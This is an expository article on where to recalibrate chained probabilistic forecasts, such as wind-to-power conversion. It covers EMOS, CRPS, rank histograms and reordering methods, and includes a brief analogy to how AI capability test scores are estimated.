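# Where to recalibrate a chain of probabilistic forecasts, and what this implies for AI capability estimates

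## Ensembles, calibration and the four choices of where to correct

In a forecast chain, the output of one model is the input of the next. Wind power forecasting is a typical example. A weather centre runs its model of the atmosphere about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run produces a forecast of tomorrow's wind at a wind farm. Meteorologists call such a set of runs an ensemble, and each run a member. The grid operator needs to know the power output, so a second model, the conversion model, turns each wind forecast into a power forecast. The more widely these power forecasts scatter, the wider the range of output the operator has to plan for and the more reserve it has to hold.

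Ensembles have systematic errors. Forecasters reduce them by recalibration, also called post-processing, which means fitting a statistical correction to past forecasts and their outcomes. In a chain that converts wind forecasts into power forecasts, they can correct the wind forecasts, the power forecasts, or both. Experiments have not always found that correcting the wind forecasts improves the power forecasts, even though better inputs ought to give better outputs.

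### Why weather centres run ensembles, and how ensembles go wrong

A weather model starts from the present state of the atmosphere, which nobody can observe completely. Small errors in that starting state grow as the forecast runs, and the model also contains approximations. A single run doesn't show how much either problem matters on a given day, so *Ensemble weather forecasting* (2020), a fact sheet from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes single forecasts as potentially misleading. To address this, forecasters rerun the model with slight changes to the starting conditions and to the model itself.

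ECMWF's user guide, *Medium Range Ensemble*, describes the current ensemble, which has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed "control", uses a grid of about 9 kilometres, and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Averaged over many forecasts, each perturbed member is less accurate than the control. The perturbed members are useful because together they cover a range of possible outcomes.

Ideally the real weather would be indistinguishable from a member of the ensemble. Raw ensembles are usually biased, meaning that their centre is too high or too low on average, and underdispersed, meaning that their spread is too small for the errors they make. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, trace both faults to an unsuitable choice of starting conditions and to errors in the model, including missing or poorly treated processes smaller than the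 grid. All the runs share a model error of this kind, so it moves every member in the same direction and adds nothing to the spread. The ensemble then covers only part of the real uncertainty. *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories* (2019) gives the same explanation. The scales also differ, because the model forecasts an average over a grid square while an anemometer measures the wind at one spot.

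### Calibration, sharpness and two histograms

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of output below 20 megawatts, output falls below 20 megawatts about 30% of the time. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distribution. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. They say a forecaster should make the distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

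A simulation in the same paper shows why calibration is not enough. On each of 10,000 occasions, the computer draws a number μ, representing the current state of the weather, and then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. Another ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. Both forecasters are calibrated, so about 90% of outcomes fall inside each one's 90% intervals. But a grid operator would much prefer the informed forecaster's intervals, because they are 3.29 units wide on average, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster's.

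To check the calibration of an ensemble, forecasters draw a rank histogram. They take a past forecast, sort its members from lowest to highest, and note where the verifying observation (the measured outcome) falls among them. With three members there are four possible positions: below all of them, in either of the two gaps, or above all of them. With fifty there are 51. If the observation behaves like one more member, each position is equally likely, and over many forecasts the histogram is flat. A U shape usually indicates underdispersion (too little spread), because too many observations fall outside the ensemble or at its edges. A hump in the middle indicates overdispersion (too much spread), and a slope indicates bias.

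In a calibrated ensemble of 50 members, the two outermost positions should together collect 2/51 of the observations, so about 96% should fall between the lowest member and the highest. Horat, Klerings and Lerch (2024), in *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting*, checked this for ECMWF's 50-member forecasts of sunlight at a solar plant in southern California. Only 31.1% of observations in the daytime hours of 2020 fell within the ensemble's range.

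Recalibration often replaces the members with one smooth probability distribution, which leaves no members to rank, so forecasters use the probability integral transform (PIT) instead. The PIT value is *F*(*y*), where *F* is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and *y* is the outcome. It is the probability the forecast gave to values no greater than the outcome. For example, if a forecast gives a 30% probability to 20 megawatts or less and the farm then produces 20 megawatts, the PIT value is 0.3. Calibrated forecasts have PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and forecasters interpret the shape of a PIT histogram as they would a rank histogram's.

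Both histograms can mislead. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill warns that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram, and Gneiting and colleagues rebuilt his example in their simulation. Their forecaster picks at random among three faulty methods: one too high by half a unit, one too low by half a unit, and one with the right centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast is wrong, but the faults offset one another and the histogram is almost perfectly flat. A histogram can also suggest the wrong fault. If a forecast runs too high in the mornings and too low in the afternoons, the observations pooled over the day pile up at both ends of the histogram. The resulting U shape looks like a lack of spread, but widening the ensemble would not correct the morning and afternoon biases.

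### The continuous ranked probability score

Comparing methods of correction calls for a single number that reflects calibration and sharpness at once. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

The term $\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}$ is 0 for values below the outcome *y* and 1 from *y* upwards. It is the distribution function of a perfect forecast, one that puts all its probability on what happened. The integral adds up the squared gap between that step and the actual forecast. For an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the integral reduces to a sum:

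$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{|x_1-y|+\dots+|x_M-y|}{M}\;-\;\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The first term penalizes the forecast by the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second term is the sum of the distances between members, counting each pair once, divided by *M*². It is subtracted to allow for spread.

If three ensemble members forecast 10, 14 and 18 megawatts of power and the outcome is 20, their distances to the outcome are 10, 6 and 2, which average 6. The distances between pairs of members are 4, 8 and 4, which add up to 16. Dividing this by 3² = 9 gives 1.78. The CRPS is 6 − 1.78 = 4.22 megawatts.

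Widening the ensemble to 6, 14 and 22 megawatts keeps the same centre. The average distance to the outcome rises to 7.33, but the allowance for spread rises to 3.56, so the score improves to 3.78. The wider ensemble does better because the outcome lay outside the narrow one. If the farm had produced 14 megawatts, the narrow ensemble would have scored 0.89 and the wide one 1.78. Extra spread therefore lowers the average score only if outcomes fall that far from the centre often enough. Three identical forecasts of 14 megawatts receive no allowance for spread, so their score against an outcome of 20 is the plain error, 6.

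The CRPS is a proper score, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution that the outcome actually comes from. It has the same unit as the quantity being forecast. To compare wind farms of different sizes, researchers usually report the skill score, the percentage by which a method lowers the average CRPS relative to a benchmark. Lowering the average CRPS from 4.22 to 3.78 is a skill of about 10.5%.

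Raw ensembles can do badly on this measure. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, scored two 50-member ECMWF ensembles, one from the centre's physics-based model and one from its AI model, against wind measurements at 9,246 stations between September and November 2025. Both had strongly U-shaped rank histograms, especially at short range, and a worse average CRPS than a climatological forecast made up of the latest 50 wind observations. After recalibration, both clearly beat that baseline for forecasts up to 11 days ahead.

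Ensembles can also be too wide. ECMWF widened its surface wind ensemble in November 2024, and Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, attribute part of a marked improvement in the wind CRPS to the extra spread. They also report that some members had become rather extreme. The next version of the model, which ECMWF put into service on 12 May (ECMWF, 2026), cuts the spread of surface wind by 15%. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, justify the cut by saying the spread had become excessive.

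The ensemble with the excessive spread is the same physics-based ensemble that Kocsis and Baran found far too narrow. Both findings can hold because they rest on different comparisons. Kocsis and Baran compared grid-square forecasts directly with readings from single stations, so all the local variation inside a square counts as forecast error. Polichtchouk and colleagues found that the reduced spread made the wind CRPS worse on that kind of test, but that the loss nearly disappeared once they allowed for the difference between a station and a grid square. Geography may also contribute, since the spread was reduced mainly over the oceans and most weather stations are on land. Whether an ensemble is underdispersed therefore depends on the observation used to check it. In a forecast chain, that observation changes from the wind at a point or over a grid square to the output of a whole wind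 farm or region.

### Four strategies

Phipps, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts*, compared four ways of handling a chain, and Horat and colleagues later applied the same four to solar power. Both teams used ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) as their standard correction. EMOS replaces an ensemble with one probability distribution whose centre and spread depend on the ensemble's mean and variance.

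| Strategy | Procedure | Assumption about the errors |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Run the raw weather members through the conversion model and keep the results | Neither model has systematic errors large enough to need correcting |
| Input correction only | Recalibrate the weather forecasts, then run the corrected forecasts through the conversion model | The errors that matter arise in the weather forecasts, and the conversion model adds few of its own |
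| Output correction only | Run the raw members through the conversion model, then recalibrate the power forecasts | One correction at the end can also deal with the errors that came in with the weather |
| Both | Recalibrate the weather forecasts, convert them, then recalibrate the power forecasts | Neither correction is sufficient alone |

Input correction needs an extra step because EMOS yields a distribution, while a conversion model takes individual values. Phipps and colleagues therefore drew 51 new values from the corrected distribution of each weather variable, one for each raw member, and ran those through the chain. For output correction, they refitted the correction every day by comparing the power forecasts of the preceding 40 days with the power generated.

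Input correction therefore requires past observations of the weather, and it leaves any fault in the conversion model untouched. Output correction requires past observations of the final quantity. It can correct for the combined effect of faults anywhere in the chain, but it cannot separate a bad wind forecast from a bad conversion. It also depends on the recent past resembling the present, and a power record shifts when an operator adds turbines or shuts some down for maintenance. Both kinds of record may be approximate. Phipps and colleagues treated a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past conditions, as the true weather. Horat and colleagues used satellite estimates of sunlight and a simulated record of the plant's output.

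Testing AI systems involves a similar choice. Testers sample many attempts at each problem from a model, a grader marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and a formula combines the marks into one score, such as the share of problems the model solves at least once in ten tries. People then infer from the score what the system could do outside the test. Errors can enter at each step, so testers could correct the marks, the final figure or both. Two differences from wind power forecasting may affect which is best. Members of a weather ensemble differ because forecasters vary the starting conditions to represent their uncertainty, while attempts differ because an AI model generates its answers partly at random. Also, a wind farm's meter shows the actual power output within a day, but for many claims about what an AI system can do, nobody ever takes the corresponding measurement.

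## How ensemble model output statistics corrects a forecast

EMOS is a form of regression. Forecasters had long fitted regression lines to past forecasts and observations to remove the bias from a single forecast. They could turn the corrected forecast into a probability forecast by putting a bell curve around it, as wide as the typical past error, but the curve then had the same width every day. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) made the width depend on the ensemble's spread, which carries some information about the size of the coming error. In the paper's forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, the correlation between the ensemble's variance and the squared error of its mean was 0.33.

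### The formula and its four coefficients

For an ensemble with mean $\bar x$ and variance $S^2$, the corrected forecast of a quantity *Y* is a normal distribution:

$$Y\sim\mathcal N\bigl(a+b\,\bar x,\;\;c+d\,S^2\bigr)$$

The first expression is the centre and the second is the variance. The coefficient *a* removes a constant bias, such as when a model's forecast winds are always one metre per second too strong. The coefficient *b* removes an error that changes with the forecast value, such as when a model overestimates strong winds but not light ones. The coefficient *c* adds uncertainty missing from the ensemble even when all its members agree, including the model error they share. The coefficient *d* stretches or shrinks the ensemble's spread.

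Suppose five members forecast winds of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10 metres per second. Their mean is 9 and their variance is 0.4. With *a* = −1, *b* = 1.05, *c* = 1.5 and *d* = 1.25, the corrected centre is −1 + 1.05 × 9 = 8.45. The corrected variance is 1.5 + 1.25 × 0.4 = 2.0, three quarters of which comes from *c*. The standard deviation is 1.41, so the 90% interval runs from about 6.1 to 10.8, while the raw members ranged only from 8 to 10.

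On a less settled day the members might be 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. The mean is still 9, so the centre stays at 8.45. The ensemble variance is now 8, which makes the corrected variance 11.5 and the 90% interval about 2.9 to 14.0.

Neither *c* nor *d* may be negative. If the spread was only weakly related to the errors in the past data, the fitted *d* is close to zero and EMOS produces a bell curve of nearly constant width. This happened in one of Gneiting and colleagues' examples, a pressure forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia. Over the 40 days used for fitting, the correlation between spread and squared error was only 0.11, and *d* was 0.00 to two decimals.

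Their original formula has a separate weight for each member in place of the single *b*. This suited their ensemble because its five members started from different weather centres' analyses, so some were reliably better than others. Using only the ensemble mean made their scores up to 7% worse. In the ECMWF ensemble, no perturbed member is reliably better than another, because member 7 today has no particular connection to member 7 yesterday. The perturbed members must therefore all share one coefficient.

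### Fitting the coefficients

Forecasters collect past ensembles with their verifying observations and look for the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS. For a normal distribution with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,\bigl(2\Phi(z)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here Φ and φ are the distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. With this formula, a computer can score any trial set of coefficients on the past data and adjust them until the average score stops falling. In the first wind example, the raw members score 1.68 and the corrected distribution 0.88 if the observed wind is 7, but 0.08 and 0.41 if it is 9. The more often the wind falls outside a tight ensemble, the larger the fitted *c* will be.

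The older alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the past observations most probable. It penalizes a large miss by roughly the square of the error, so a few bad misses can widen every forecast. The CRPS penalty grows only in proportion to the error. For temperature, Gneiting and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain 66.7% of observations contained 72.7% with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with minimum CRPS. The difference may arise only when the chosen distribution fits poorly. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) used maximum likelihood on the grounds that the two methods perform very similarly when the distribution is well chosen.

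Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on 48-hour forecasts from spring 2000. They compared it with the raw ensemble and with an ensemble whose members had each been bias-corrected separately. A calibrated forecast would have 66.7% coverage in this table.

| Forecast | Pressure: coverage | Interval width (mb) | CRPS | Temperature: coverage | Interval width (K) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 | 1.61 | 28.7% | 2.55 | 2.07 |
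| Bias-corrected members | 40.7% | 2.77 | 1.66 | 31.1% | 2.44 | 1.89 |
| EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.39 | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.61 |

For pressure, removing the bias alone made the calibration worse. Regression pulls each member towards the average observation, so the members move closer together, and this ensemble was already too narrow. Most of the gain from EMOS on pressure therefore came from correcting the spread as well as the centre. Even so, the EMOS interval was shorter than the range of the raw members in 28% of the pressure forecasts. At Hope Airport, for example, the members ran from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, and the EMOS interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9.

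### Choosing a distribution

A normal distribution suits temperature and pressure, but it gives some probability to negative values, which wind speed, rain and power output cannot take. If a corrected wind forecast has centre 2 and variance 2, the normal curve puts 7.9% of its probability below zero. A truncated normal distribution discards that part and scales up the rest so that it sums to 1. A censored normal distribution assigns that 7.9% to the value zero, which suits quantities that often are zero, such as rain or solar power at night. Horat and colleagues censored their solar power forecasts at zero and at 20 megawatts, the most the plant could produce.

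Rainfall also has a long upper tail, because most wet days bring a little rain and a few bring a great deal. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lerch, 2017) uses a gamma distribution, which has such a tail. The distribution is shifted to the left and censored at zero, so the probability that fell below zero becomes the probability of a dry day.

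For wind speed, the choice of distribution makes little difference to the average score. Baran and Lerch compared a truncated normal with a log-normal distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, on forecasts from the western United States and from Hungary. In the United States, the two corrections lowered the raw ensemble's CRPS from 1.353 metres per second to 1.114 and 1.113. In Hungary, they lowered it from 0.804 to 0.735 and 0.740. A weighted mixture of both distributions did slightly better in each place, at 1.100 and 0.731.

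The choice of distribution matters more for strong winds, where heavier tails fit better. The generalized extreme value distribution, which is heavy-tailed, had done well on high winds but gave some probability to negative speeds. *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (Baran, Szokol and Szabó, 2020) fixes this by truncating the distribution at zero.

### Choosing the past forecasts

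A weather model's errors change with the season, hour and place, but a single set of coefficients applies the same correction everywhere. Forecasters usually address this with a rolling window, refitting the coefficients each day to data from the most recent weeks. Gneiting and colleagues tried windows of 19 to 62 days. Scores improved sharply up to about 30 days, stayed level until about 45 and then slowly worsened, presumably because the older data came from a different season. They chose 40 days, and many later studies did the same.

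Lang and colleagues tested whether a 40-day rolling window is too short by correcting temperature forecasts for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They compared the window with three other schemes. One added the 81 days around the same calendar date in each earlier year. Another used several full years and let the coefficients vary smoothly over the calendar. The third kept the short window but let the coefficients move only one small step a day. The schemes with several years of data beat the rolling window on plains, in foothills and in mountains, and usually did so even when ECMWF had refined its model's grid partway through the record. A short window adapts quickly, but its coefficients are noisy, and in this test that noise did more harm than the outdated data in the longer records.

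Fitting EMOS separately for each hour or place can likewise correct more specific errors, but it leaves less data for each fit. A single fit for the whole day cannot correct opposite biases in the morning and the evening, so Horat and colleagues also fitted EMOS separately for each hour. Their training data covered 885 days, so each hourly fit had at most 885 pairs of forecast and observation, compared with about 21,000 for the single fit. Rasp and Lerch (2018) noted in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* that a fit to all stations together has more data but cannot correct errors specific to one station.

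### Bayesian model averaging and neural networks

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is the main classical alternative. It puts a separate curve around each member and adds the curves up:

$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k\,g_k(y\mid x_k)$$

Here $g_k$ is the curve around member $x_k$, and the weights $w_k$, which sum to 1, reflect how well each member did in the past. If half the members forecast a storm and half forecast calm, BMA can give a distribution with two peaks, while EMOS with a normal distribution always gives a single peak.

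Tests have not shown much benefit from this flexibility. Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013), in *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods*, found the best version of BMA slightly better than EMOS on Hungarian temperature and wind forecasts. Phipps and colleagues found BMA slower and less well calibrated than EMOS on their weather data. They also report that weather services that routinely run such corrections use EMOS almost exclusively. ECMWF found EMOS the best of several methods in preliminary tests.

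In research, neural networks now outperform both. Rasp and Lerch still fitted a distribution by minimum CRPS, as EMOS does, but replaced the linear formulas for its centre and spread with a network. The network can use other weather variables and information about the station, and can learn nonlinear relations. Horat and colleagues, drawing on two reviews of the field, describe the gains over EMOS as substantial. Later networks also drop the fixed family of distributions. The network in *Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach* (2023) learns the shape of the distribution from the data, and improved on an earlier version that assumed a normal distribution for temperature. EMOS remains the standard baseline, partly because its four coefficients are easy to fit and inspect.

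### From a distribution back to members

The forecaster can get individual values for the conversion model by drawing them at random from the corrected distribution, as Phipps and colleagues did, or by taking quantiles at evenly spaced levels. For the first wind example, with centre 8.45 and variance 2.0, the quantiles at levels 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6 are winds of 7.08, 7.84, 8.45, 9.06 and 9.82. Gneiting and colleagues thought quantiles were probably better.

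EMOS creates a problem when the conversion model needs several inputs. *Combining low-dimensional ensemble postprocessing with reordering methods* (2015) defines EMOS as fitting one distribution for one quantity at one place and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for), so it doesn't describe how the quantities vary together. Each raw member is a complete simulated state of the atmosphere, so a member that is wet in one valley is probably wet in the next. Independent draws for the two valleys lose that link.

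Suppose a river basin has two equal halves, and three ensemble members forecast the rain in each. EMOS gives corrected amounts of 2, 6 and 10 millimetres for the upper half and 1, 5 and 9 for the lower half. The forecaster still has to decide how to pair the upper-half amounts with the lower-half amounts.

| Member | Raw rain, upper and lower half (mm) | Corrected, in an arbitrary order | Basin average | Corrected, in the raw order | Basin average |
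|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 3 | 2 and 9 | 5.5 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 and 7 | 10 and 1 | 5.5 | 10 and 9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5 | 5.5 | 6 and 5 | 5.5 |

The corrected forecast for each half is the same in both versions, but in the arbitrary order all three members give the basin 5.5 millimetres, so none of them predicts a flood. Random draws rarely give a result this extreme. But if the rain in the two halves rises and falls together, independent draws make the forecast for the basin too narrow on average.

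The last two columns show ensemble copula coupling. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables move together, apart from how each behaves alone. The forecaster ranks the raw members for each variable and puts the corrected values in the same order. Member 2 was the wettest in both halves, so it receives the largest corrected value in both. The method keeps the weather model's links between variables, including any that are wrong.

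*The Schaake shuffle* (Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2004) takes the links between places and between lead times from past observations instead. For an ensemble of 11 members, the forecaster might pick the same calendar date in each of the previous 11 years. If the date in 1998 was the wettest of the 11 in the upper half and the third wettest in the lower half, one member receives the largest corrected value for the upper half and the third largest for the lower half. The same ranking works across lead times, so a member with a wet Monday can also have a wet Tuesday.

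Clark and colleagues acknowledged that this assumes the links are the same in all weather. *A method for preferential selection of dates in the Schaake shuffle approach* (Scheuerer, Hamill and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a forecast of almost no rain for 66 hours and then heavy rain at Lake Mendocino in California. The ordinary shuffle ordered both periods by ranks from past years with unremarkable rainfall, and the resulting sequences may not be physically realistic. Scheuerer and colleagues instead chose past dates whose rainfall resembled the corrected forecast, which improved both the weather inputs and the river flow forecasts made from them. *Using the Schaake shuffle when calibrating ensemble means can be problematic* (Shrestha, Robertson and colleagues, 2020) shows that totals over several days can also remain unreliable if successive raw forecasts are much more,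 or much less, alike than successive observations.

How much the reordering matters depends on the conversion model. Phipps and colleagues used independent draws because ensemble copula coupling had made no noticeable difference to their wind power forecasts. Their power model calculates each hour's output from the weather for that hour alone, so links between one hour and the next could not affect it. A river model adds up rain over days and across a whole basin, so links between times and places affect its results directly. *COBASE* (2025) proposes another reordering method, with EMOS as its first step.

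### What the method needs

EMOS can correct only the errors that appear in its training data, so it needs many past forecasts paired with observations. Gneiting and colleagues had 16,015 pressure observations from 102 days. They fitted one set of coefficients for the whole region, so a 40-day window held roughly 6,000 pairs, compared with at most 40 from a single station. These pairs carry less information than 6,000 independent ones would, because neighbouring stations record similar weather on the same day.

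The forecasts must also come from a system that has not changed much. ECMWF's 15% cut in the spread of surface wind, for example, lowers the ensemble variance by about 28%. If the same cut applied to the two wind examples and the forecaster kept the old coefficients, the corrected variance on the settled day would fall only from 2.0 to 1.86, because most of it comes from *c*. On the unsettled day it would fall from 11.5 to 8.7, making the 90% interval 13% narrower even though the actual wind had not changed.

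Some weather centres get around this by running their current model on past dates. These runs, called reforecasts, give a long record from one unchanged system. They take a lot of computing, and Gneiting and colleagues considered them infeasible in many cases. Scheuerer and colleagues had reforecasts from an American ensemble for 1985 to 2010, enough to fit a separate temperature model for each place, lead time and month. They could use these reforecasts because the river basins they studied had temperature and rainfall records for the same years.

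## Why calibrated inputs can give a miscalibrated output

A calibrated wind forecast can still produce a power forecast that is too narrow, too wide or biased. Correcting the power forecast at the end of the chain fixes most of these faults, but some information may already be lost by then. Real forecasts usually have several faults at once, so constructed examples with round numbers show the causes more clearly.

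### The conversion model adds its own error

A turbine does not always produce the same power at the same wind speed. *Short and long-term wind turbine power output prediction* (2017) fits a power curve, which gives a turbine's expected output at each wind speed, to measurements from 2013. Clear errors remain, partly because output also depends on other variables.

Suppose a wind farm's output in megawatts is three times the wind speed in metres per second, plus a conversion error. The true uncertainty of the wind has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, which becomes 6 megawatts after conversion. The conversion error has a standard deviation of 4 megawatts and is unrelated to the wind error. Unrelated errors add up as squares, so the true uncertainty of the power is

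$$\sqrt{(3\times 2)^2+4^2}=\sqrt{52}\approx 7.2$$

The raw wind ensemble has a spread of 1, half of what it should be, so the power forecasts have a spread of 3. Correcting the input doubles the wind spread to 2 and the power spread to 6. The power spread is still too small because the conversion model gives only one power value for each wind speed, so the ensemble members include none of the conversion error.

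| Forecast | Spread of power forecast (MW) | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Expected CRPS (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 51% | 4.54 |
| Input correction only | 6 | 83% | 4.10 |
| Output correction | 7.2 | 90% | 4.07 |

The coverage figures follow from the normal distribution. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so the interval from the corrected wind forecast extends 9.9 megawatts each way. That is only 1.37 times the true standard deviation, and a normally distributed outcome falls within that distance 83% of the time.

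Input correction achieves 93% of the possible improvement in CRPS here, but its intervals miss the outcome 17% of the time instead of 10%. Someone who compares methods only by CRPS could therefore overlook a fault that matters to an operator planning reserves. The fault is smaller when the conversion error is small relative to the converted wind error. If the conversion error were 1 megawatt instead of 4, the true uncertainty would be 6.1 megawatts and input correction alone would give 89.5% coverage.

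Output correction can correct both faults at once. If the raw wind spread is always half what it should be, the weather part of the power variance should be four times the raw value. The conversion error adds 4² = 16. EMOS can represent this exactly with *c* = 16 and *d* = 4, which gives a variance of 16 + 4 × 9 = 52 on the example day.

The forecaster could also repair the problem inside the chain, by adding a random error with a standard deviation of 4 to each converted member. Correcting the inputs would then be enough. Valdez, Anctil and Ramos represent the missing uncertainty similarly, by running several river models instead of one (*Choosing between post-processing precipitation forecasts or chaining several uncertainty quantification tools*, 2022). Phipps and colleagues did not represent this uncertainty in their wind power chain. They suggest that correcting only the weather neglects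 the power model's own biases, which may be why their calibrated weather inputs gave an uncalibrated power forecast.

### Errors that cancel

Correcting the inputs can also make the output worse. Suppose the wind forecasts are 2 metres per second too high, which adds 6 megawatts to the power forecast, and the conversion model underestimates power by 6 megawatts. The two errors cancel, so the raw power forecasts are unbiased. Once the forecaster removes the bias from the wind forecasts, the power forecasts are 6 megawatts too low. If they still have the correct spread of 7.2 megawatts, the coverage of their 90% intervals falls from 90% to 79%.

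Such a match need not be a coincidence. A forecaster may fit the conversion model to past wind forecasts and the power that followed. If those forecasts were always 2 metres per second too high, the best fit is

$$\text{power}=3\times(\text{forecast wind}-2)=3\times\text{forecast wind}-6$$

A conversion model fitted to past wind forecasts already corrects for their bias, so recalibrating the forecasts as well removes the same bias twice. Phipps and colleagues avoided this by fitting their power models to reconstructed past weather instead of past forecasts. The other solution is to refit the conversion model whenever the input correction changes.

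Errors in spread can cancel too. In the first example, a wind ensemble with a spread of 2.4 would be too wide for the wind, but it would give the correct power spread of 7.2 because its excess width would make up for the missing conversion error. Calibrating that ensemble would narrow the power spread to 6 and lower the coverage from 90% to 83%.

Refitting the conversion model does not always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system like those in self-driving cars, in which one model estimates depth from a pair of camera images and other models use that estimate to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. One car detector's precision score still fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and another's from 33.6 to 32.8.

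The likely reason is that the new depth model, despite a lower average error and better estimates at close range, was worse at long range, where most of the cars were. For pedestrians, Wu and colleagues counted only those within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better, but one detector still got worse. It had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had probably become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model improved the detector's results.

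### Inputs that are calibrated only on average

Wind forecasts can have the same problem because a turbine's power is more sensitive to changes in wind speed at some speeds than at others. *The impact of the spatial resolution of wind data* (2024) describes four regions in a turbine's power curve. Output is zero in very light winds, then rises with the cube of the wind speed, then stays at its maximum from the rated speed upwards. It returns to zero in extreme winds, when the operator shuts the turbine down to avoid damage. An increase from 8 to 9 metres per second raises power by about 42%, while an increase from 15 to 16 usually has no effect. *Weather-Driven Flexibility Reserve Procurement* (2022) concludes that a wind error matters only if it falls on the rising part of the curve or moves the forecast into a different region.

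A wind forecast can therefore have the right coverage overall but the wrong coverage where power depends on wind speed. Suppose that on half the days the wind is on the flat part of the curve and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1. On the other half it is on the rising part, and the standard deviation is 2. If the raw ensemble's spread does not distinguish the two kinds of day, the fitted *d* is zero and EMOS gives every forecast the same width. With a standard deviation of 1.6, the 90% intervals would contain 90% of all wind observations. But they would contain 99% of the observations on the flat part and only 81% on the rising part, where errors in wind speed affect the power forecast.

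*Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) distinguishes stronger and weaker meanings of "calibrated". The strongest is auto-calibration, which requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes that follow have exactly that distribution. The constant-width wind forecasts fail this test because outcomes after a forecast of strong wind vary less than the forecast distribution implies. Auto-calibration is hard to check for anything other than yes-or-no events, so forecasters usually use weaker tests, such as whether the PIT histogram is flat.

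Another option is to test the wind forecasts in terms of power. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) shows that a forecaster can apply almost any function to the members and the observation, then draw a rank histogram of the results. The function could be the conversion model itself, in which case the forecaster would convert the observed wind to power in the same way as the members and see where it ranks among them. A histogram that is not flat would point to the wind forecasts, since the observation and the members went through the same conversion. If that histogram is flat but one based on metered power is not, the error is in the conversion model.

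It also follows from Allen and colleagues' argument that a curved conversion does not by itself spoil calibration. If the observed weather is statistically indistinguishable from an ensemble member, the two remain indistinguishable after any conversion. But they must be indistinguishable across all the input variables jointly, and EMOS corrects the variables one at a time.

### Inputs corrected separately

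Suppose an operator needs the total output of two wind farms. Each farm's forecast error has a standard deviation of 6 megawatts, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.8 because the same weather systems affect both farms. The variance of a sum or difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A\pm B)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2\pm 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where ρ is the correlation. For the total, this gives 36 + 36 + 57.6 = 129.6, or a standard deviation of 11.4 megawatts. If the forecaster calibrates each farm's forecast and then draws values for the two farms independently, the last term disappears and the spread is only 8.5. The 90% intervals for the total then contain 78% of outcomes, although the forecast for each farm is perfectly calibrated.

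The same independent draws give too much spread for the difference between the farms. The true standard deviation is 3.8 megawatts and the forecast's is again 8.5, so nearly every outcome falls inside the 90% interval. Differences matter when an operator needs to know how much power will flow between two regions, or how quickly output will change. *Predicting power ramps from joint distributions of future wind speeds* (Muschinski, Lang and colleagues, 2022) deals with sudden changes in output, called ramps, whose probability depends on the wind at several times together. Independent draws for each hour would jump up and down and produce too many ramps.

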